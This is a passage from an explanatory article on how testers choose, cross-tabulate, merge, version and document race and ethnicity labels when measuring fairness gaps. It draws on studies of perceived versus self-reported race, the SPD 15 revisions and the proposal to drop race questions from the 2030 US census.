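| Hispanic | White | 400 | 5% | 15% |
| White | Hispanic | 400 | 15% | 25% |
| White | White | 7,600 | 5% | 4.5% |

Both systems have error rates of 13% for Hispanic people and 5.5% for White people when people are grouped by self-reported ethnicity, and 15% and 5% when they are grouped by perceived ethnicity. A tester who published both comparisons, but not the cross-table, would conclude that the systems behave identically.

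System A's errors depend entirely on how people look. It has a 15% error rate on people whom annotators see as Hispanic, whatever they call themselves. System B does worst on people whose two labels disagree. An identity check might produce this pattern if it flagged applicants whose photograph didn't seem to match the ethnicity on their form. The developer of system B would then need to change that comparison, which wouldn't help with system A.

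Dropping people with conflicting labels, on the assumption that the conflicts are mistakes, could change the measured gap. Haskell (2022) reports in *Comparing self-identified, parental, and perceived race in survey data* that recorded race changed between survey settings for about 14% of non-Hispanic American adolescents, and that the changes did not appear to be random errors. Larger differences between the race of students and that of their biological parents were also associated with worse outcomes.

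#### A study of arrests

The sociologists Andrew Penner and Aliya Saperstein compared interviewers' racial classifications with how people identified themselves in a survey of nearly 11,000 young Americans, according to UC Irvine's *Odds of arrest 3 times higher for people viewed as black* (2015). Interviewers classified 33 people as Black who did not identify as Black, and gave a label other than Black to 45 who did.

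Six years later, the researchers compared the groups' odds of having been arrested, accounting for behaviour and other factors associated with arrest. The odds for the 33 people were three times those of people who neither identified as Black nor looked Black to interviewers. The odds for the 45 were indistinguishable from that comparison group's.

This suggests that perception matters more than identity for arrests, as one would expect if police respond to appearance. But the result is based on 78 people, and the researchers caution against generalising from it. With only 45 people in the second group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of identity.

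#### A study of health

In *Using "Socially Assigned Race" to Probe White Advantages in Health Status*, Jones, Truman and colleagues (2008) analyzed survey responses from 34,775 adults in seven US states and the District of Columbia. The survey asked people for their own race and ethnicity, and then "How do other people usually classify you in this country?" The second question measures reflected race, the race people think others see, so the answers could differ from an annotator's labels.

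| Self-identified | How others usually classify them | People | In excellent or very good health |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | 25,951 | 58.6% |
| Hispanic | White | 404 | 53.7% |
| Hispanic | Hispanic | 936 | 39.8% |
| American Indian | White | 146 | 52.6% |
| American Indian | American Indian | 108 | 32.0% |
| More than one race | White | 236 | 53.5% |
| More than one race | Black | 102 | 30.7% |

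Within each group, people whom others saw as White reported better health. Adjusted for age, education and questionnaire language, the difference was 8.7 points for Hispanic people, 15.4 for American Indians and 23.6 for people of more than one race. Self-report alone would have given a single figure of 42.4% for all American Indians and hidden the large difference among them.

The choice of label matters much less for some groups than for others. The unadjusted health gap between White people and American Indians was 16.0 points by self-report and 22.2 points by reflected race. The gap between White and Black people barely changed, from 14.4 to 14.6 points, because 96% of people who identified as Black said that others saw them as Black.

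Jones and colleagues call the results preliminary but compelling evidence that racism affects health. The results fit that explanation, but people whom others see as White may also differ in wealth. The analysis did not adjust for income, which 13.7% of respondents hadn't given. Vargas, Sanchez and Kinlock, in *The Enhanced Self-Reported Health Outcome Observed in Hispanics/Latinos*, found some support for a White advantage among 1,200 Latinos, but the advantage depended on factors such as where they were born.

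### Small cells

Cross-tables quickly end up with too few people in each cell. SPD 15's seven categories allow 127 combinations of answers. Crossing these with seven perceived categories gives 889 cells, and separating women from men doubles that to 1,778. Most would be empty, so the tester has to decide which to publish.

Jones and colleagues reported health only for cells with at least 50 people. This ruled out people who identified as Black but whom others saw as White, because there were only 28 of them. For the percentages of each group that others saw as White, Black and so on, the team generally required a relative standard error below 30%. This is the standard error divided by the estimate. For an error rate *p* among *n* people, it is

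√((1 − *p*) ÷ (*np*)).

A cell with 50 people and an error rate of 10% has a relative standard error of 42%, which is above the 30% limit. It would need 100 people to meet the limit, or about 545 if the error rate were 2%. A minimum number of people therefore does not ensure a precise estimate when errors are rare.

But hiding every imprecise result would lose useful information. The 50-person rule would have hidden the result for the 33 people in the arrest study. It is usually better to publish such a result with its confidence interval and a warning, provided the cell is large enough to protect people's privacy.

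Privacy needs a stricter rule, because readers can often work out a hidden number. If a row has 400 people and the published cells contain 350 and 46, the hidden cell must contain 4. The tester has to hide a second cell or leave out the total. Publishing two tabulations can also reveal a hidden number. In the first example, anyone who knows that 300 people selected "Black" and 200 selected only "Black" can subtract to find the 100 who selected both. Subtracting the error counts gives the number of errors for that group.

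#### Merging cells

Merging cells solves both problems, but the tester should choose which cells to merge based on the question. *Self-identified Race and Ethnicity and How this is Perceived* (Zajdel, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) examines the health of 23,010 prisoners. For about 30% of them, perceived race differed from their own answer. Some combinations of the two labels contained few people, so the researchers recorded only whether the labels matched.

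That variable loses the direction of the mismatch. For system A above, it would combine Hispanic people seen as White (5%) with White people seen as Hispanic (15%) and give 10%, which describes neither group. *Socially Assigned Race and the Health of Racialized Women and Their Infants*, which used Massachusetts survey data, instead merged the perceived categories into "white" and "nonwhite". This keeps the direction, so the data can show whether being seen as White is an advantage, but not whether being seen as Black has a different effect from being seen as Asian.

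Under SPD 15, agencies that merge categories to get enough people must name the merged categories in the label and not call the group "other". Readers can then see who is in the group from a label such as "American Indian or Pacific Islander".

#### Intersections

For combinations such as race and gender, a tester can use only each person's main label and keep the second label for overall results. It also helps to choose in advance a few combinations where there is reason to expect a problem, such as darker-skinned women in a test of face analysis.

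A non-significant result for a small group is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Barnes and colleagues found that White, East Asian and Indian computer science professors wrote papers with people of their own race more often than expected by chance. They found no significant pattern for Black, Latinx or Southeast Asian professors, but acknowledged that there may have been too few professors in these groups to detect one.

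### Keeping scores or forcing categories

Reporting a single category for each person can hide how strongly the evidence supports it. For example, three annotators might judge whether each of 1,000 people looks Black, and a tester could then calculate the system's error rate separately for people with zero, one, two and three "Black" votes.

| "Black" votes | People | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 5% |
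| 1 | 100 | 7% |
| 2 | 100 | 10% |
| 3 | 200 | 12% |

With majority labels, the error rates are 11.3% for people labelled Black and 5.3% for everyone else. The individual votes also show that errors increase steadily as more annotators see someone as Black, which is better evidence that the system responds to appearance. Keeping these votes takes no extra work.

BISG probabilities are also worth keeping, but a tester shouldn't average them with annotators' votes, because they estimate self-reported race and not appearance.

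For skin tone, the result can depend on where the tester divides the scale. Suppose a camera is tested on 100 people for each of the ten Monk shades, and its error rate is 4% for shades 1 to 7 and 12% for shades 8 to 10. The gap between light and dark skin is 4.8 percentage points if "dark" starts at shade 6, and 8 points if it starts at shade 8.

Fitting a straight line to all ten shades avoids choosing a cut-off but can also mislead. Here the line would rise by about one point per shade, suggesting a difference between shades 1 and 7 that doesn't exist. *Race/Ethnicity, Perceived Skin Color, and the Likelihood of Adult Arrest* avoids this by not assuming that each step in colour has the same effect. A tester with enough people can do the same by reporting every shade separately.

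Categories are still necessary when a law requires them, as New York City's law on hiring audits does, and some analyses are simpler with one label per person. Barnes and colleagues, for example, needed to count pairs of co-authors who were the same race. Their software checked the races in sequence against confidence thresholds, and the order affected its accuracy. A dataset that stores the original scores lets others try a different threshold or order.

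### Choosing the main label in advance

Every choice described above gives a company another chance to find a convenient result. Meding and Hagendorff (2023) use the term "fairness hacking" for testing several attributes or fairness measures and reporting only those that support the desired conclusion.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured how much such choices can matter. They trained 61,440 versions of a model that predicts whether Americans on low incomes have public health insurance, and scored each version in 28 ways. The scoring methods differed in three respects:

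- whether they compared all racial groups separately or White people with everyone else
- whether they left out small racial groups
- which people they included, such as only US citizens or only residents of Los Angeles

The fairness score was the largest difference between groups in either the true positive or the false positive rate, so 0 was best and 1 was worst. For 94.5% of the models, the score varied by at least 0.9 depending on the scoring method. One model scored 0.638 when the researchers included everyone and kept all the groups separate, but it scored 0 with another method.

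These figures probably exaggerate how much results would vary in a careful test. The smallest racial group made up only about 0.01% of the training data, and errors on a handful of people could push the score close to 1. But merging groups can hide a gap even when none of them is small. If 500 Asian people with an error rate of 3% were added to the first example in this section, everyone outside the White-only group would have a combined error rate of 47 ÷ 800 = 5.9%. That is less than one percentage point above the White-only rate, although the Black-only rate would still be 12%.

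Besides naming the main label in advance and publishing the results for every other label, the tester should therefore also write down the tabulation, any mergers or cut-offs, and the size of gap that would require action before seeing any results. If someone outside the team keeps a dated copy, later changes can be detected. Simson and colleagues go further and calculate the result for every reasonable combination of choices, so readers can see whether the main result is unusual.

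Statistical corrections for multiple tests reduce false alarms, but as Meding and Hagendorff point out, they also make a non-significant result more likely, and a company may want one. The Bonferroni correction, which they discuss, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so three labels would each need to pass at 1.7% instead of 5%. A company that says its system has no important gap should have to show that the whole confidence interval lies below a limit it set in advance. For example, an interval from −1 to 7 points can't support a claim that the gap is under 5.

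#### When the labels lead to different conclusions

Suppose the developer of system A decided in advance to use perceived ethnicity as the main label and to fix any gap of 8 points or more. The system fails because the gap is 10 points by perceived ethnicity, although it is 7.5 by self-report. If self-report had been the main label, the system would have passed, but the developer should still have reported prominently that it failed by perceived ethnicity.

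The tester should calculate the gaps for perceived and self-reported labels on the same people before interpreting a difference between them. If everyone has a perceived label but only 6% have stated their ethnicity, the gaps may differ because the people who answered differ from those who didn't.

A label should also get less weight if it is much less accurate than the other for the concept being tested. Errors in inferred race can hide a real skew, as Imana and colleagues showed for advertising, so a large gap by self-reported race and none by inferred race may mean only that the inferred labels are poor. The tester can check this by comparing the two labels for each person, but only if the dataset has kept both.

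## Revising categories and keeping results comparable

The 2024 revision of SPD 15 moved Iranian Americans, for example, from "White" to a new category, "Middle Eastern or North African" (MENA). If a bank adopts the new categories, its error rate for White customers may change even though its software and customers are the same. To compare this year's result with last year's, a tester has to work out how much of the difference comes from the change in categories.

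### Three versions of SPD 15

The Office of Management and Budget created SPD 15 in 1977, largely because federal agencies needed comparable data for their new duties to enforce civil rights laws. It has revised the standard twice. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) summarises the earlier versions.

| Version | Categories | People of mixed background |
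|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Four races, with Hispanic origin recorded separately | One category, "which most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community" |
| 1997 | Five races (Asian and Pacific Islander became separate), with Hispanic origin still separate | May choose more than one race |
| 2024 | Seven categories in one question, including Hispanic and MENA | May choose any number of the seven |

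The 1977 rule classified people of mixed background by how others saw them, while the 1997 version made self-identification the preferred method, so the two versions measured different concepts. Two people with the same parents could therefore have different labels if one was classified in 1985 and the other in 2005.

The main reason for the 2024 revision was that many Hispanic people didn't see themselves in the list of races. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of people who identified as Hispanic, more than 23 million, either gave no race or were counted only as "Some Other Race". The problem had been growing since 1980. Most federal forms couldn't offer "Some Other Race", and the law requires it only on the census and the American Community Survey (ACS), the Census Bureau's large annual sample survey.

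The MENA category had been under discussion since the 1990s. The Office of Management and Budget left it out in 1997 because people disagreed about how to define it, for example by language or geography.

### Testing the new question

The Census Bureau tried out the combined question and the MENA category in its 2015 National Content Test, using a nationally representative sample of 1.2 million housing units. It gave different groups of households different versions of the form, then re-interviewed respondents in about 75,000 cases to learn how they understood the questions and preferred to identify. Far fewer Hispanic people chose "Some Other Race" when given the combined question.

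Some commenters in the public consultation said that any MENA category should include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese. The Office of Management and Budget compared this proposal with the categories that members of those groups had chosen in the test. People could choose more than one, so the percentages can add up to more than 100%.

| Respondents | Answers without a MENA option | Answers with a MENA option |
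|---|---|---|
| Armenian | White 90.8%, Some Other Race 9.6% | White 79.0%, MENA 12.6%, Some Other Race 9.3% |
| Somali | Black 96.2% | Black 94.2%, Some Other Race 4.8%, MENA 0.0% |
| Sudanese | Black 98.4% | Black 87.2%, MENA 8.0% |

Most people in all three groups still chose their old category, so the Office of Management and Budget didn't list these groups as examples under the new one and called for more research. This is a sensible reading, but people may use the examples listed under a category to decide whether they belong in it, so adding "Armenian" might have changed how Armenians answered.

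#### The Afro-Latino objection

The strongest opposition to the combined question concerned Afro-Latinos, people who are both Black and Latino. When ethnicity and race are separate questions, a Black Dominican says that she is Hispanic and then has to consider her race, but on the combined question she can tick "Hispanic or Latino" and stop. Critics expected many people to do this, which would reduce the count of Afro-Latinos. They also objected that the format implies "Hispanic" is a race.

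The National Content Test found no significant difference between the formats in the estimated number of Afro-Latinos. The estimate was slightly higher with the combined question when the form also had detailed checkboxes and spaces for write-in answers. But in later interviews, about half of the participants who had selected both "Hispanic or Latino" and "Black or African American" when they were recruited chose only "Hispanic or Latino" on the combined question.

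The Office of Management and Budget adopted the combined question and prioritized research on how to encourage Afro-Latinos to select both the Black and Latino categories. The large test is better evidence about national totals than a set of interviews, but its most reassuring result came from the detailed form, and agencies can apply for permission to use only the seven broad categories. A company that uses only those seven categories has less reason to expect the same result. It should check how many Black Latino respondents don't select Black before using the answers to test for discrimination against Black people.

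A late test also led the Office of Management and Budget to remove a sentence from the proposed instructions. The experts who drafted the revision wanted to add "Note, you may report more than one group" to encourage multiple answers, but it caused a sizeable drop in them.

### Delays and a reversal

The 2024 standard is still in force, and agencies have until 28 March 2029 to comply. They were supposed to publish their compliance plans by September 2025, but the Office of Management and Budget postponed that date to March 2026 and then to March 2027, without changing the 2029 deadline.

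In *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024), the Census Bureau announced that it would use the new standard in the 2027 ACS, and it repeated the plan in a December 2025 notice. In a supplement dated 11 May 2026, it then said that the survey would keep the 1997 standard, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026). The League of Women Voters objected that the change appeared in a supporting document but not in the public notice that invited comments.

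The Bureau didn't answer Talking Points Memo's request for comment. Meghan Maury-Fox, who served on the committee that helped write the standard, said that after more than a decade of testing, the only possible reason for the reversal was political. Two weeks after the reversal, the Center for Renewing America published a case against the 2024 standard. Russell Vought, who now directs the Office of Management and Budget, founded the think tank. It argues that finer racial categories produce more grievances and support diversity programmes and racially drawn voting districts.

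That objection is to the government sorting citizens by race at all, so better evidence about question wording can't settle it. The Bureau hasn't given its reason, so this objection may not be it.

Dataset documentation should say "SPD 15, 1997 version" or "SPD 15, 2024 version", because "the federal categories" is now ambiguous. A US company that adopts the seven categories of the 2024 version now will have no ACS figures for 2027 that use the same list.

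### The proposal to stop asking about race in the census

In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed a rule that would bar questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census form. According to the Insights Association's *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026), the 2030 census would be the first since 1790 without data on race and ethnicity.

The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) gives a constitutional reason for dropping the questions on race and ethnicity: the census exists to count people so that House seats can be divided among the states, and this count "should be colorblind". The notice also claims that the questions put privacy at risk and that dropping them would improve response rates, as Schneider reports in *Millions wouldn't be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn't be gathered* (2026).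 The federal government would still have race data, because it could take it from existing records and continue to ask about race in the ACS and other surveys.

Critics reply that the census has uses beyond dividing up seats. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, says the rule would remove data needed to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Public health advocates say it would be harder to see which communities a disease affects. Schneider adds that the administration had banned the privacy protections used for the 2020 census only months earlier, which weakens the privacy argument. The claim about response rates is easier to settle, because the Bureau could send forms with and without the race question to random households and compare how many come back.

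The proposal could also move the census from self-report to record matching. The Bureau already combines government records to determine people's race when it works with administrative data. In *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (2026), Contreras writes that the proposal leaves open whether that system would replace people's own answers in 2030. The ACS would still collect self-reports, but only from a sample of households, so its figures for small groups and areas are less precise.

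The proposal had not become a final rule by mid-November 2026. The extended comment period closed on 2 November, and the campaign site Hands Off Our Census (2026) counted 149,928 comments. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reports that most comments opposed the proposal, though 45 House Republicans wrote in support. People who comment on a federal rule are not a random sample of the public, so the comments are weak evidence of public opinion.

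By law, the Bureau must send Congress the census topics by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions by 1 April 2028. A new president could revoke the rule after taking office in January 2029, but would have little time to restore a question and test it. The National Association of Counties' *Proposed Rule on the 2030 Census* (2026) points out that putting the residence criteria into the Code of Federal Regulations would make them harder to change. The ban on race questions would go into the same code.

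### Bridging old and new answers

Bridging means estimating how people who answered one version of a question would have answered another. For example, after the 1997 revision let people pick more than one race, the US National Center for Health Statistics needed to know which single race those who picked several would have chosen under the old question. It used a health survey that had asked people who picked several races which one best described them.

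A designer switching to a list with a MENA category could ask a sample of people both the old question and the new one. Suppose they answer as follows, with other groups left out for simplicity.

| New answer | Old answer "White" | Old answer "Black" | Old answer "Some other race" |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Black | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| MENA | 80% | 5% | 15% |

Let *nᵢ* be the number of people who gave new answer *i*, and *mᵢⱼ* the share of them who would have given old answer *j*. The estimated number of people in old category *j* is the sum of *nᵢ* × *mᵢⱼ* over all the new answers.

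This year's test includes 700 White, 200 Black and 100 MENA people. Under the old list, about 0.98 × 700 + 0.80 × 100 = 766 would have been counted as White and about 0.99 × 200 + 0.05 × 100 = 203 as Black.

Now suppose the system makes errors on 5% of White people, 10% of Black people and 12% of MENA people. The gap between Black and White people is 5 points. Last year, with the old list, it was 4.3 points, so the system seems to have become less fair. To check, the tester calculates this year's error rates for the old categories:

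White: (0.98 × 35 + 0.80 × 12) ÷ 766 = 5.7%

Black: (0.99 × 20 + 0.05 × 12) ÷ 203 = 10.0%.

The difference is again 4.3 points. The gap seemed to grow only because the White group's error rate no longer includes MENA people, for whom the system works badly.

#### When a bridge fails

The calculation assumes that, among people who gave the same new answer, the system's error rate doesn't depend on their old answer. That could be false for a face-recognition system if MENA people with lighter skin were more likely to have chosen "White". If the system's error rate were 10% for the 80 MENA people who would have chosen "White" and 20% for the other 20, the bridged gap would be 4.7 points instead of 4.3. The designer can check this by running the system on the people who answered both questions.

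A matrix is also usually safer for converting new answers back to the old list than for converting old answers into new ones. In this example, 80% of MENA people would have been White under the old list, and that share may be similar in another city. Converting old answers into new ones requires the share of the old White group who would now choose MENA. Here that is 80 ÷ 766, or about 10%, but it could be close to zero in a city with few Middle Eastern residents. The drawback of converting back to the old list is that it hides the group that the revision was meant to reveal.

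Like BISG probabilities, the shares in a matrix are better suited to group figures than to labelling individuals.

US agencies have little official help so far with comparing data collected under the old and new standards. When the Office of Management and Budget adopted the 2024 standard, it withdrew its guidance from 2000 on implementing the previous one. Commenters had already asked for new bridging tools, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *American Community Survey and Puerto Rico Community Survey Sign-On Letter* repeats the request for advice on such comparisons.

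### The multiracial boom of 2020

The categories can stay the same while the rules for coding answers change. According to the census, the number of Americans of two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020. The multiracial share of the population was 3.4% the year before the 2020 census and 10.2% in the census itself, according to Princeton SPIA's *Research Record*, and births and changes of identity can't plausibly explain a tripling in one year.

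*The Multiracial Complication* (Starr and Pao, 2024) traces most of the jump in the multiracial count to a new algorithm. The 2020 form gave people space to write in their family's origins (Fortune, 2025). If someone ticked one race but wrote in an origin that the algorithm didn't assign to that race, it recoded the person as multiracial. Starr and Pao object that origins differ from identity. A woman who ticks only "White" has classified herself as White, regardless of where a grandparent was born.

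The Census Bureau agrees in part, saying that improvements in the question, coding and processing account for a substantial share of the increase, along with demographic change. The disagreement is about how large that share is and whether the new coding was an improvement. The new coding would be an improvement if the label were meant to record ancestry, but the question asked people for their race.

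Recoding can affect a fairness test as well as a population count. Suppose a test of 1,000 people includes these three groups:

| Answer | People | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked only "White", with an origin coded as White | 750 | 30 |
| Ticked only "White", with an origin coded as another race | 50 | 6 |
| Ticked two or more races | 40 | 2 |

If the tester uses the boxes people ticked, the error rate is 36 ÷ 800 = 4.5% for White people and 2 ÷ 40 = 5% for multiracial people. If an algorithm moves the 50 people in the second row from White to multiracial, the rates become 30 ÷ 750 = 4% and 8 ÷ 90 = 8.9%. The gap grows from half a percentage point to nearly five, even though no answers changed and the system made no new errors. A tester can find the cause quickly only if they have the original answers as well as the final categories.

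### Revising a fairness dataset

The designer should store people's ticked and written answers unchanged and keep the coded categories in separate columns. The public file may have to leave out the write-ins, as FHIBE's does. Organisations that have to delete individual answers under Article 4a of the EU's AI Act should create any bridging matrix before doing so, since a table of totals with no very small cells carries much less risk than the individual answers.

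Each taxonomy also needs a version number, stored with every label and every published result. The numbering can follow a common software convention, in which the first digit changes when an update breaks compatibility and the second when it doesn't. Splitting "Asian" into "Chinese", "Korean" and so on could take a list from version 1.0 to 1.1, because the new groups still add up to the old one. Moving Iranians from "White" to "MENA" requires version 2.0, as does changing the concept or source, such as replacing annotators' labels with self-reports, even if every category keeps its name.

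The mapping from raw answers to categories should be public and have its own version number. In November 2024 the Census Bureau (2024) published a proposed code list showing how it would classify each detailed answer to the new race question, and invited comments. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights complains that the Bureau has yet to finalise the list, but publishing the draft let outsiders look for questionable rules before anyone used them. A small research team can publish its own mapping as a two-column spreadsheet.

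#### The overlap sample

To build a bridge between the old and new categories, some people have to answer both versions of the question. If they see the two together, they may try to make their answers consistent, so it is better to ask a few weeks apart and vary the order. A control group should answer the old question twice. If 3% of its members change their answer, the designer shouldn't attribute changes of that size to the new list.

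Small groups need to be oversampled. If 1% of users are MENA, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten MENA respondents, and even with 100, the 80% in the matrix has a margin of error of about eight points. A cheaper method is to ask everyone the new question, then ask the old question of all the MENA respondents and a random sample of the rest.

A simpler method is to give each version to a random half of users, as the National Content Test did with its households. This shows how the totals change but not which people moved between categories, so it can't produce the matrix.

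Annotator labels are easier to revise in one respect, because the photographs are still available. New annotators can label a sample of old pictures under both the old and new instructions, or relabel the whole dataset if there is enough money. Inferred labels can't be revised until new source tables are available. LinkedIn, for example, needs new tables before it can add a MENA category.

When a new version of the category list comes out, the tester should publish results under both the old and new lists at least once. Otherwise a company could hide a problem by switching lists just as results under the old one began to show it.

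#### When to review the list

Revising categories too often makes trends hard to follow, which is a reason to leave an imperfect list alone. The Office of Management and Budget kept its category names in 2024 partly for continuity, despite requests to replace "Black" and "White" with regional terms. But a list that is revised only after complaints can stay inadequate for decades, as it did for the growing number of Hispanic people who had no usable race label.

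A designer can decide in advance what will trigger a review of the categories. For example, a review might start when more than 5% of any group skip the question or choose "Not listed", or when 50 people write in the same answer. Launching the product in a new country or a change in the law should also prompt a review. Checking the thresholds separately for each group matters more than their exact values. The 23 million Hispanic people without a listed race in 2020 were only about 7% of the US population, so a 10% threshold for the whole population would have missed them.

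### What the documentation should record

People who use a dataset years later will know only what its creators wrote down. Mickel, who criticised the lack of justification for racial categories in AI research, proposes a documentation template called CIRCSheets, in which developers explain why they chose their racial categories, what they assumed, and how people were assigned to them. Mickel also wants developers to consider context, since their categories may be irrelevant or meaningless where someone else uses the data.

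An international group published the STANDING Together recommendations for health datasets in 2024. They cover attributes such as age and sex as well as race. Under the first set, dataset maintainers should describe who is in the dataset, how they recorded and categorised personal attributes, what is missing, and which biases they know about. Under the second, people who use the data, for example to develop a diagnostic tool, should identify the groups at risk of harm in their own setting and check how well the tool works for them. This division makes sense because a hospital that releases X-rays can't foresee every use, but it can report that it copied patients' race from admission forms.

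The two proposals fit together well, and a version history is easy to add to either. For an imaginary dataset of 12,000 US app users, the entry for race might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Concept | Race and ethnicity as people classify themselves on a form |
| Categories | The seven in SPD 15, 2024 version, chosen for comparison with US federal data that use the same version; not tested outside the US |
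| Question | Full wording and order of options, in English and Spanish |
| Source | Self-report, March to May 2026 |
| Missing answers | 6% skipped the question and 2% chose "Not listed"; no answers imputed |
| Coding | Mapping 2.1; a write-in never overrides a ticked box |
| History | Version 2.0 replaced 1.0 in March 2026 and added MENA; matrix based on 1,500 people who answered both versions |
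| Known problems | Only 110 MENA respondents; some Afro-Latino users may have ticked only "Hispanic or Latino" |
| Next review | March 2029, or earlier if "Not listed" passes 5% in any group |

Documentation can't make a poor label valid, and both proposals are voluntary. But most of these entries take minutes to write while the people who made the decisions still remember them, and may be impossible to reconstruct later.
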